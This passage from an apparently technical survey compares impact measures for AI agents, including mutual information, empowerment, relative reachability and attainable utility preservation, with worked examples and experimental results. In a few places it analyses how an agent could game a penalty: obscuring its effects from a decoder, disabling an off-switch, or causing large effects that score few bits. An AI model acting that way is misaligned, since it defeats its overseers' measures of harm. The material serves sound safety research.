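1. Compute the average forecast P(Y), and the divergence D(a) of each action's own forecast P(Y|a) from it.
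2. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

Actions whose consequences differ most from the average become more probable. In the path-and-vase example, with both paths equally likely at first, the divergences are 0.208 bits for the short path and 0.415 bits for the long one. Raising 2 to these powers gives multipliers of 1.155 and 1.333, and after normalization the short path's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.464.

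| Round | Probability of the short path | Information (bits) | Largest divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.317 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.320 | 0.359 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The capacity always lies between the last two columns. It cannot be less than the information that some particular choice of probabilities achieves. It cannot be more than the largest divergence because, for any fixed forecast r(Y),

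I(A;Y) ≤ Σ p(a) D(P(Y|a)‖r(Y)) ≤ max D(P(Y|a)‖r(Y))

The first inequality holds because the average divergence is smallest when r is the true average forecast P(Y). The second holds because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

The analyst can stop once the two columns are close enough. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) gives a stopping rule that guarantees a result within any chosen distance of the capacity, and notes that the information never falls from one round to the next. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no computable stopping rule can guarantee action probabilities within a chosen distance of the optimum. This matters little for an impact measure, which needs only the capacity.

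The number of actions is a bigger problem. According to *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024), the computation needed for m inputs, n outputs and an error of ε is on the order of mn log(m)/ε in the classical analysis. A robot with five options at each of ten steps has almost 10 million action sequences, and each one is a separate input.

The algorithm also treats its table of probabilities as exact. Song and colleagues used it to find the maximum influence available in the Tower of Hanoi, estimating the probabilities by counting outcomes in simulated play. Counting tends to overestimate information, because chance differences between actions look like effects. If m actions have no effect on n possible outcomes, the estimate from N runs will average about (m − 1)(n − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits instead of zero. For two actions, 100 outcomes and 1,000 runs, that is 0.07 bits.

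### Continuous dynamics that are close to linear

Forces and temperatures have infinitely many possible values, so a table cannot hold them. But if an action's effect is proportional to its strength and the noise follows a normal distribution, the capacity has a simple formula. For one action and one outcome it is

C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/σ²)

where g is the effect of one unit of action, P is the largest average squared strength the agent can use, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Both the noise and the limit on strength are necessary, because without either one the capacity is infinite.

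If there are several independent effects, the agent must divide P among them. The best division is called water-filling, because it matches how an amount P of water would settle in a container whose floor has height σ²/g² under each effect. The depth of the water above each part of the floor is the share of P that effect receives.

Suppose a robot has one motor that drives its wheels, with g = 2, and another that runs a pump whose vibration reaches a shelf, with g = 0.5. The noise variance is 1 for both, so the floor heights are 0.25 and 4. If P is 3, the water rises only to 3.25, so the pump motor gets no power and the capacity is 1.85 bits. If P is 10, the water reaches 7.125, and the pump motor contributes 0.42 of the total 2.83 bits.

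At the lower power, the total is 1.85 bits whether or not the pump shakes the shelf. A capacity computed over everything at once can therefore fail to reveal a weak side effect when the intended effect is strong. The capacity for the shelf alone is 0.40 bits.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use a matrix to select the variables to read. They approximate a nonlinear system by its response to very small actions, measured from the path it would follow if the agents did nothing:

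E ≈ max ½ log₂ [det(CFΣFᵀCᵀ + N) / det N]

Here F holds the sensitivity of the later state to each action, C selects the variables, N describes the sensor noise, and Σ describes how the actions vary within the power limit. This approximation can miss thresholds. For example, a vase that topples only after a hard push doesn't respond to small pushes, so its sensitivity is zero and it contributes no bits.

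Shah and colleagues applied the method to two linked pendulums and to a simulated flock of 125 agents. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise and adjusts its own distribution of actions until no agent can gain by changing. With an impact measure built this way, each robot's score falls when several shake the same shelf, because the others add noise, even though the shelf shakes more.

In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) handle unknown dynamics by training neural networks to compress camera images and action sequences into short lists of numbers, chosen so that the later state is a linear function of the actions. They then apply water-filling to those numbers. On a simulated pendulum, the resulting map of influence resembled one computed from the true equations. In a box with two tunnels, influence was lower in the corners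 and inside the tunnels, where walls block many moves.

The comparison on the pendulum was only qualitative, and the absolute number of bits is less reliable than the pattern. Zhao and colleagues assume a fixed amount of noise in the compressed description, so scaling up the values in that description would raise the estimate even if the pendulum stayed the same.

### Deterministic dynamics

If each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome, as on Klyubin and colleagues' grid, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a grid world with five actions. Five actions give about 2 × 10²² possible sequences over 32 steps, but a search can record which cells are reachable without listing every sequence.

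With a horizon of 32 steps, nearly every cell had the same value, because the agent could get almost anywhere from almost anywhere. Schneider and colleagues wanted a training signal that distinguishes good positions from bad ones, so they summed the values over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight. For an impact measure, the flat result is informative because it shows that where the agent starts does little to limit what it can eventually do.

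For continuous outcomes, the analyst divides the reachable area or volume by the size of the smallest difference that counts. If the one-metre shelf described earlier is also 30 cm deep, it offers 3,000 positions to the nearest centimetre, or 11.6 bits. In a noisy environment, the logarithm of the number of outcomes is still an upper bound. The vase is either broken or intact, so an agent can have at most 1 bit of influence over whether it is broken.

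### Samples and a decoder

An analyst who has only records can train a decoder, a model q(a|y) that estimates the probability of each action from the outcome. The more the outcome reveals about the action, the better the decoder can do:

I(A;Y) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a|y)]

E is the average over actual pairs of action and outcome. The full expression is called a variational lower bound on the mutual information. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* derives it by showing that the mutual information exceeds the bound by the average divergence between the true probabilities of the actions, given the outcome, and the decoder's probabilities, which is never negative.

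Four decoders give very different results for the delivery robot that takes each path half the time.

| Probability of the short path after a broken vase | Probability of the short path after an intact vase | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3% | 0.311 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | −0.672 |

The true information is 0.311 bits in every row. Only the decoder in the first row has the right probabilities. The decoder in the last row gets a negative score because it is overconfident when the vase is intact.

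The analyst could instead predict outcomes from actions, but there are usually far more possible outcomes than actions. In a grid, only one move leads from a cell to a given neighbour, so the start and end cells identify the action.

The decoder should guess the whole sequence of actions when the agent acts more than once. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that twice chooses 0 or 1, in an environment whose final state shows only whether the choices differed. If the choices are random, each one alone shares no information with the final state, as with the two matching coins described earlier, so adding up the one-step figures misses the 1 bit that the pair shares with it.

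H(A) is harder to compute for a sequence of actions if the agent responds to what it sees, because the analyst must average over everything the agent might have seen on the way. Replacing this average with the probability that the policy gave each action at the time can make the estimate too low. Suppose a robot waves left or right according to the colour of a card, and someone then removes the card. The final scene contains no information about which way the robot waved, so the correct value is 0 bits. The replacement gives −1 bit, because the policy gave the action probability 1 and the decoder can do no better than chance.

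### Neural and contrastive estimators

Mutual Information Neural Estimation, or MINE, trains a network T to give high scores to pairs of actions and outcomes that belong together. It uses the bound

I(A;Y) ≥ E[T] over real pairs − log E[exp T] over shuffled pairs

with natural logarithms, so the result is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show why this is hard to compute from data. A few very rare shuffled pairs with huge scores can dominate the second average. If the sample misses them, the estimate can exceed the true value, so the guarantee of an underestimate is lost too. They also found an error in the original argument that a moderate number of samples is enough.

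Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE train a network on a multiple-choice task. Given an action and K outcomes, the network must identify the one outcome that actually followed the action. The estimate, a lower bound on the mutual information, is log₂ K minus the network's average loss in bits. Since the loss cannot be negative, the estimate never exceeds log₂ K, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates, and doubling the number of candidates raises this cap by only one bit.

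The false candidates must come from runs with the same starting state as the true one. Otherwise, the estimator also counts the information that the starting state gives about the outcome. Suppose a robot is equally likely to work in either of two houses. Any later photograph shows which house it is, so the estimate includes that one bit even if the robot did nothing.

Song and colleagues address this by training two scores, one from the current observation and the action, and the other from the observation alone. Subtracting the second from the first removes the starting state's contribution. But each score contains a remainder that the subtraction may not cancel, and the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound. This explains the negative score for invalid logins mentioned earlier.

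### Upper bounds for penalties

An agent penalized according to a lower bound on the mutual information can reduce its penalty by making its effects harder to decode, without making them any smaller. Using an upper bound prevents this but requires more knowledge.

The variational marginal is one upper bound, based on the inequality from the Blahut–Arimoto section. The analyst needs the true probabilities P(Y|a), perhaps from a simulator, and replaces the average forecast with a convenient substitute r. For the robot that takes each path half the time, a substitute that gives the vase a 50 per cent chance of breaking yields a bound of 0.5 bits, compared with the true 0.311. A substitute with a 20 per cent chance of breakage gives 0.322 bits for each path. The average over the two paths is then 0.322 bits however often the robot takes each one, so this is an upper bound for any policy.

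The analyst can learn r, the approximate distribution over outcomes, from samples. McAllester and Stratos point out that the average of −log r(y) over real outcomes overestimates their entropy. With N samples, the sampling error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if r never assigns extremely small probabilities. Subtracting the known conditional entropy H(Y|A) then gives an upper bound on the mutual information, apart from that sampling error. If the analyst must learn P(Y|a) too, the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, because subtracting an overestimate of H(Y|A) can push it below the true value.

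The other common choice is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which *CLUB* (2020) introduces:

CLUB = E[log₂ P(y|a)] over real pairs − E[log₂ P(y|a)] over shuffled pairs

The contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) takes the average of log P(y|a) over real pairs of action and outcome, then subtracts its average over shuffled pairs. It doesn't require an approximation of P(y), and it is an upper bound if P(y|a) is correct, but it can be very loose. Suppose an agent takes a short or a long route equally often, and the short route breaks a vase half the time while the long route never does. The bound is then infinite, because shuffling pairs the long route with a broken vase, an outcome with probability zero. If a cat breaks the vase on one long trip in a thousand, the bound is 1.24 bits. The true mutual information is 0.306 bits, and it could never exceed 1 bit because the vase has only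 two states.

With a learned model q(y|a), the formula gives

I(A;Y) + D(P(A)P(Y)‖Q) − D(P(A,Y)‖Q)

where Q is the joint distribution p(a)q(y|a). The result is an upper bound only if the shuffled pairs diverge from Q at least as much as the real pairs do. A model that has learned nothing about the action's effects fails this condition. It gives the same average score to real and shuffled pairs, so the formula returns zero bits however much influence the agent has. A poorly trained CLUB estimator is therefore unsafe as a limit.

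For a few coarse variables, trials can provide an upper bound without a model of the environment. If a robot makes 1,000 independent trips along each of two paths and never breaks the vase, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident for each path that the chance of breakage is below 0.3 per cent. If both chances are that low, the capacity is at most 0.0016 bits. This result applies only to those two paths under the conditions of the trials.

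### What a sample can guarantee

McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on every estimator that gives a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information for any distribution. Given N samples, with N at least 50, such an estimator will almost always return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. That is 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

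The reason resembles the birthday problem. Someone who draws N outcomes and sees no repeats cannot tell whether there are infinitely many possible outcomes or only some multiple of N². In the second case, the entropy is at most about 2 log N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed the entropy. An estimator that must be right in every case therefore cannot guarantee a value above that bound.

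The limit does not matter for effects as simple as a broken vase, but it does for an agent that writes long documents or rearranges thousands of files, because such an agent's actions could share hundreds of bits with future world states. A low guaranteed minimum for that agent is not evidence that its influence is low.

McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional variables with known mutual information. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. The table shows some of their results, converted to bits.

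| True information | Contrastive estimator | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

The contrastive estimator stops at its cap of log₂ 128, or 7 bits. The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own method, which fits one model to Y and another to Y given A, then subtracts the second entropy estimate from the first. This method was by far the most accurate, although its estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. They chose each estimator's settings using the true mutual information, so these results are best cases.

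### Results for language-model agents

Song and colleagues tested their estimator in two text games, a five-by-five grid and a four-disk Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the on-policy information by counting. Across positions, the rank correlation between the estimated and counted values was 0.80 to 0.94, which supports the estimator's ranking of positions more than the size of its estimates. The typical error was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where it was over half the 0.29 bits that reasoning agents averaged.

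Rewording the game's messages made the counting method much less accurate, because the method treated two descriptions of the same position as different states. Its typical error was 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.048 and 0.127 bits for the learned estimator.

On WebArena, a collection of simulated websites, the average estimates for three OpenAI models ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 bits. GPT-4o had the highest estimate in all four domains. Training the estimator three times on GPT-4o's runs in the Reddit domain gave estimates of 0.76, 0.72 and 0.66 bits. In simulated airline customer service, the estimates for three sizes of Qwen model were 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits.

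Nobody knows the true mutual information in these environments. Song and colleagues compared the estimates with task rewards and found a rank correlation of 0.39 across all the WebArena results. This comparison tests whether influence correlates with capability, so it gives little reason to trust the estimates as measurements of impact. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

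### Checks to run

Before using an estimator, an analyst should test it on a case where the answer is known. For example, the vase channel has a capacity of 0.322 bits, and an agent on an open grid has a capacity of log₂ 13 bits after two moves. The test case should involve roughly as many bits as the real one, since an estimator that works at 6 bits may fail badly at 150. For safety work, it is also useful to plant a weak effect and check that the estimator detects it. If a robot takes short and long paths equally often, and leaves a drawer open on a tenth of its short trips and never on long ones, the drawer's state shares 0.052 bits with the choice of path.

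The estimator should also return a value near zero for a variable the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. McAllester and Stratos ran a similar check by pairing English sentences with the wrong German translations. The estimate fell from 54.7 bits for the real pairs to −2.6 bits for the mismatched ones. An error of 2.6 bits is small compared with the estimate for real translations, but it is larger than the information in whether a vase is broken, which is at most one bit. Anyone who shuffles an agent's records this way should exchange outcomes only between runs with the same starting state.

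The analyst should repeat the estimate with larger decoders and more data, always testing the decoders on runs they were not trained on. If a lower bound keeps rising, the true figure is probably higher. Song and colleagues found that their estimates stabilized after about half the data, but that the choice of text encoder and the amount of fine-tuning affected accuracy. A stable estimate can still miss effects that the decoders are unable to detect. For example, the encrypted log described earlier would score about zero with every decoder that lacked the key.

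## Checking the bits against measures of how far the world moved

An estimator can pass all these checks and still give a number that has little to do with the size of an effect. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button to cut the electricity to a million houses. The agent can only press it or not, so its choice shares at most 1 bit with the world. They also imagine an onlooker who writes down everything the agent does. If the agent makes 1,000 independent choices, each between two equally likely options, the notes share 1,000 bits with its actions, even though the agent has affected nothing but the notes.

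The main alternatives to mutual information measure how far the world has moved from a baseline, or what the agent can no longer achieve.

### Distance from a baseline state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, β is the weight of the penalty, s′ is the baseline state and d measures how far the actual state deviates from it. The two simplest penalties are

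- distance from the starting state, d(sₜ; s₀)
- distance from an inaction baseline, d(sₜ; sₜ⁽⁰⁾)

where sₜ⁽⁰⁾ is the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had done nothing. The designer has to choose d. It could be the number of variables whose values differ, or the straight-line distance between two lists of measurements.

Krakovna and colleagues look for a measure that depends on how the world works instead of how someone describes it. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

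R(x;y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the agent's best chance of ever getting there. A designer could then penalise unreachability, 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which is high when the agent cannot easily return to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

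### Relative reachability

Relative reachability considers every state the agent might want to reach, and averages the losses:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a world consists of a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and let γ = 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all possible combinations unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999. The penalty grows with the damage, but it is almost the same for ten broken vases as for a hundred.

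The penalty also depends on how finely someone describes the states. If a vase can be intact or in any of 1,000 arrangements of shards, and the robot can rearrange the shards, breaking the vase removes only one of the 1,001 reachable states. The penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which would fix this example, but someone would have to supply the weights.

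Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in small gridworlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In Vase, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls, and should not put it back afterwards. In Box, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path leaves the box movable. Each agent learned for 10,000 episodes, and the results were averaged over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the unsafe behaviour.

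| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Relative reachability from the starting state | 0 | High | High |
| Relative reachability from inaction, discounted | High | 0 | High |
| Relative reachability from stepwise inaction | High | High | High |
| Unreachability from stepwise inaction | High | High | 0 |

The stepwise baseline compares each action with stopping at that moment. The two zeros for relative reachability correspond to the interference and offsetting described at the start. The agent interfered by taking the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it was, and it offset its rescue of the vase by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

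Krakovna and colleagues tested every penalty under favourable conditions. They computed the baseline with a perfect simulator, then tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. A designer who could measure those preferences in deployment would not need an impact penalty. The results are therefore good evidence about which incentives each formula creates, but weaker evidence that anyone could set the formula up correctly elsewhere.

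### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns Qᵢ(s,a), the most discounted reward of type i that it could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

Penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

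where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

R(s,a) − λ Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward, λ is a weight, and Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s,∅). Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from growing when someone multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten.

Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and another gives 1 point for each step the robot is in the kitchen, where it is now. With a discount of 0.9 per step, each has a value of 10 if nothing happens. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second at 10, so the penalty is 10, the scale is 20 and the ratio is 0.5.

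The absolute value makes gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can keep collecting rewards of every type, so its attainable utilities rise. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested the method, known as AUP, in five gridworlds. Two were versions of the box and vase worlds. The other three contained, respectively, a pedestrian the agent could bump into, an off-switch it could disable, and a moving pallet it should not stop. In each trial they drew 30 random auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a value between 0 and 1, and the agent learned for 6,000 episodes. An AUP agent that also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five worlds. An ordinary learner failed in three, and relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed in the off-switch and vase worlds.

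AUP without planning failed the off-switch test too, because the agent could still disable the switch after pausing for one step. Comparing a single action with a single pause therefore gave a difference of only 1 point, whereas comparing it with being shut down would have given 250. The baseline and the look-ahead mattered as much as the choice of utilities. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same design choices, and the stepwise results of Krakovna and colleagues support this expectation.

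Random auxiliary rewards worked, and five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. But these worlds had very few objects, so almost any goal depended on them.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and concluded that such measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single random auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* kept the form of the penalty but replaced the learned utilities with arbitrary scores, such as smaller language models' ratings of a proposed action. It also adjusted λ after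 each observed success or failure.

### The same cases under every measure

None of these experiments included a penalty on information, so the comparison requires a calculation. The example is a small world that contains the vase, the power button, the onlooker, a fan that turns by itself, and a dispenser with two medicines. A patient can take only one dose. Normally each of the robot's two commands delivers the matching medicine, but a technician may have swapped the bottles. The button works once, and nobody can restore the power.

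In the table, distance is the number of variables that change. The variables are each house, each line of the onlooker's notebook, the vase, the patient's treatment and the angle of the fan. Relative reachability uses γ = 1 and counts only states that the robot could bring about at the start. Attainable utility uses one auxiliary reward, the total number of intact vases, lit houses and cured patients, without rescaling. The information column assumes that all the robot's options are equally likely. The other columns score the outcome named in the row.

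| Outcome | Mutual information (bits) | Distance from start | Distance from inaction | Relative reachability | Change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken on the short path | 0.311 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power cut to a million houses | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 actions written down | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0 |
| Fan turned by itself | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
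| Right medicine given | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Wrong medicine given | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Mutual information clearly succeeds only for the fan. It is a thousand times higher for the notebook than for the blackout, and it is the same for the right and wrong medicines.

Both distances rank the blackout far above everything else, but only because the designer chose to count houses. They still rank the notebook above the vase. A designer could correct that by leaving notebooks out or giving them less weight, but either change would be a judgment about what matters.

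Relative reachability does surprisingly badly. The blackout removes half of the reachable states, as the broken vase does, because the robot could only have all the houses lit or all of them dark. Filling the notebook removes almost every state, since the robot can no longer choose what to write in it. Relative reachability counts states, so it has much the same weakness as mutual information. A real blackout would score higher if it also stopped the robot from doing many other things.

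Attainable utility gets every row right because its auxiliary reward is defined over houses, vases and patients. With a random reward for each state, as in the gridworlds, nothing would make a dark city count for more than a broken vase. The column also depends on the power staying off. If the robot could restore it at any time, both the loss of attainable utility and relative reachability would be close to zero throughout the blackout.

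### Why relabelling leaves the bits unchanged

The definition of mutual information explains its column. Written out in full, it is

I(A;Y) = Σ p(a,y) log₂ [p(a,y) / (p(a) p(y))]

The sum contains only probabilities, so an outcome y affects it only through how often y occurs and which actions it occurs with. Swapping the two medicines exchanges two terms of the sum and leaves the total unchanged. Replacing "one lamp goes out" with "a million houses go dark" changes no term. The 2026 goal-revelation paper proves a related result about relabelled outcomes for people pursuing goals.

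This invariance was an attraction earlier, but a designer cannot have it for fans without also having it for blackouts. Any measure that gives the same value after every reversible renaming of the outcomes must give a large change the same value as a small one with the same probabilities.

Comparing the futures with the agent on and off does not help. The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of 1 bit whenever the outcome always reveals whether the agent was on. In the Box world, the agent has to move the box either way, so pushing it to the side and jamming it into the corner both score 1 bit. Like unreachability, a penalty on this divergence would give the agent no reason to take the longer route.

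Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar failure for a penalty on lost empowerment. If the agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable. The number of distinguishable futures can stay the same, in which case the agent incurs no penalty for destroying the sushi.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Renaming the actions has no effect, for the same reason that renaming outcomes has none, but changing what counts as one action does. Suppose a robot can switch off any one of a million houses. If it picks the house with a single command, its one-step empowerment is 19.9 bits. If it types a six-digit code, the first digit gives it at most 3.3 bits, and it needs six steps to reach 19.9. An analyst comparing two robots should therefore fix the horizon in seconds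 or completed operations instead of commands.

### Adding up the bits variable by variable

One way to bring size back is to compute the information for each part of the world separately and add the results:

Σ I(A;Yᵢ)

Each of the million houses shows whether the robot pressed the button, so the blackout now scores a million bits. The notebook stays at 1,000 and the vase at 0.311, so the order looks much better than before.

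The sum differs from the ordinary mutual information by an amount that the definitions of entropy give directly:

Σ I(A;Yᵢ) − I(A;Y) = T(Y) − T(Y|A)

where T(Y) = Σ H(Yᵢ) − H(Y) measures how much the parts of the world depend on one another, and T(Y|A) is the same quantity for someone who knows the action. When the button is the only thing that links the houses, T(Y) is 999,999 bits and T(Y|A) is zero. The sum therefore rewards an agent for avoiding effects that many things share, which is roughly what a designer wants.

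But the total depends on how the designer divides the world into variables. If the electricity company records power by district, and each of 1,000 districts holds 1,000 houses, the same blackout scores 1,000 bits, as many as the notebook. If each house instead has light sensors in five rooms, the blackout scores five million bits. The designer doesn't have to choose a distance between states, but does have to choose a list of variables, which also determines how much each change counts.

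The sum can also miss an effect altogether, as in the earlier example of the matching coins, and it undercounts harm that is thinly spread. In the poison example, each of the million residents contributes about 0.000017 bits, so the sum is only 17 bits for about a thousand extra patients. If the agent could instead make a thousand particular residents ill with certainty, the number of extra patients would be about the same, but the sum would be 960 bits. For small changes in probability, the information grows with the square of the change, so spreading a fixed amount of harm over more people shrinks the total.

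### Replacing the divergence with a distance

Mutual information is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which ignore how far apart the outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions by treating probability as a pile of earth. It is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other, where moving an amount of probability costs that amount times the distance it travels. Substituting it for the divergence gives

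W(A;Y) = Σ p(a) W(P(Y|a), P(Y))

With distance again measured by the number of variables that differ, the button scores 500,000 because, whichever option the robot takes, half of the probability in the average forecast must move between outcomes that differ in a million houses. The notebook scores 500 because a random page of notes differs from the actual one in half its lines. The vase scores 0.25 and the fan scores zero. The right and wrong medicines still both score 0.5 because swapping the bottles doesn't change the distance between the medicines.

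Like on-policy information, this average is zero for an agent that always does the same thing. Directly comparing the futures with the robot on and off avoids this problem. A robot that always cuts the power then scores 1,000,000, and one that always takes the short path scores 0.5. The score is finite even if some outcomes are impossible with the robot off, as long as no two outcomes are infinitely far apart. Total variation is the special case in which any two different outcomes are exactly 1 apart, which is why it could not measure the size of a change.

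Unlike mutual information, the Wasserstein variant can measure how far the world moved, but it also requires a distance between world states. Moving a wardrobe may rank above cutting the power if the distance counts displaced atoms, and breaking a vase may rank above moving the wardrobe if it counts money.

One way to derive the distance from the world itself is to use temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, which does not depend on how anyone describes the states. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses it for robots that learn skills. If pressing the button again would restore the power, the lit city and the dark city are one step apart, so the blackout has size 1. The broken vase also has size 1, even though it can never become intact again, because breaking it takes one step and METRA's conservative version takes the shorter of the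 two directions. Because temporal distance counts only the agent's steps, it can understate the impact of a powerful agent, which can do enormous harm in very few steps.

### Agents trained to maximise information

Experiments with learning robots show that, in practice too, the number of bits does not reliably indicate how far the world moved. In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent receives no task. At the start of each episode it gets a random code z, called a skill, and it earns reward when an observer could recover z from the states the agent visits. This trains the agent to maximise the mutual information I(S;Z) between states and skills. Researchers hope the agent will learn varied behaviours, such as walking in many directions.

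Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that agents often learn to hold slightly different poses instead. They trace this to the invariance described above. The reward depends on how well a network μ can reconstruct the skill from the state:

−½ E‖z − μ(s)‖²

Suppose there are two skills, −1 and +1, and the agent ends up at −0.01 metres for one and +0.01 for the other. The network can multiply the position by 100 and recover the skill perfectly. Walking ten metres each way would earn no more, and it is harder to learn.

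Their alternative, LSD, rewards the agent for

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states and φ is a learned description of the state. The condition, called a Lipschitz constraint, prevents φ from stretching small differences. In the example, stopping at 0.01 metres now earns at most 0.01 and walking ten metres earns up to 10.

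Park and colleagues compared LSD with six earlier methods on simulated robots, repeating each experiment eight times. On a four-legged robot called Ant, most of the earlier methods learned static postures, while LSD learned to travel in almost every direction. To measure coverage, they ran 200 random trajectories and counted the one-by-one squares of floor that the robot visited. LSD covered the most squares on both Ant and a humanoid robot, even compared with versions of the earlier methods modified to focus on position.

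Park and colleagues also measured the average difference between the first and last states. On Ant and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, robots trained to maximise mutual information with DIAYN or DADS changed the state less than a robot that moved at random. Training had increased the mutual information but reduced how much the robots moved. In a task that required the runner to jump over hurdles, both methods did worse after longer training in skill discovery. Park and colleagues attribute this to predictable, motionless poses being easy to decode.

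LSD measures distance between the numbers that describe a state, so it has trouble when those numbers are the pixels of a camera image. METRA addresses this with temporal distance. It replaces the divergence in I(S;Z) with a Wasserstein distance and simplifies the result to a reward very similar to LSD's:

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for states one step apart

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, mostly with eight runs each. METRA covered the most ground in most of the environments. It was the only method that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from camera images. The mutual-information methods, including one with an extra reward for exploration, left large parts of the environments unexplored.

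Seohong Park led both studies, and each promotes its own method, so their rankings deserve some caution. The observation about static skills is better supported, because the LSD paper credits an earlier study with reporting the same behaviour and *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) cites three papers for it. Researchers also disagree about how much mutual information itself is to blame. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) reinterprets METRA in terms of contrastive learning, the multiple-choice training described in the previous section, and derives a simpler method that still belongs to the mutual-information family. That suggests an information objective can work if something else, such as a constrained description of the state, supplies the scale.

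The agents in these experiments maximise information, whereas an agent under an impact penalty would minimise it. The experiments show that a learning system can find behaviour with many bits and hardly any movement. They did not test whether a penalised agent would find behaviour with few bits and large effects. The button example shows that such behaviour exists, and the penalty gives an agent no reason to avoid it.

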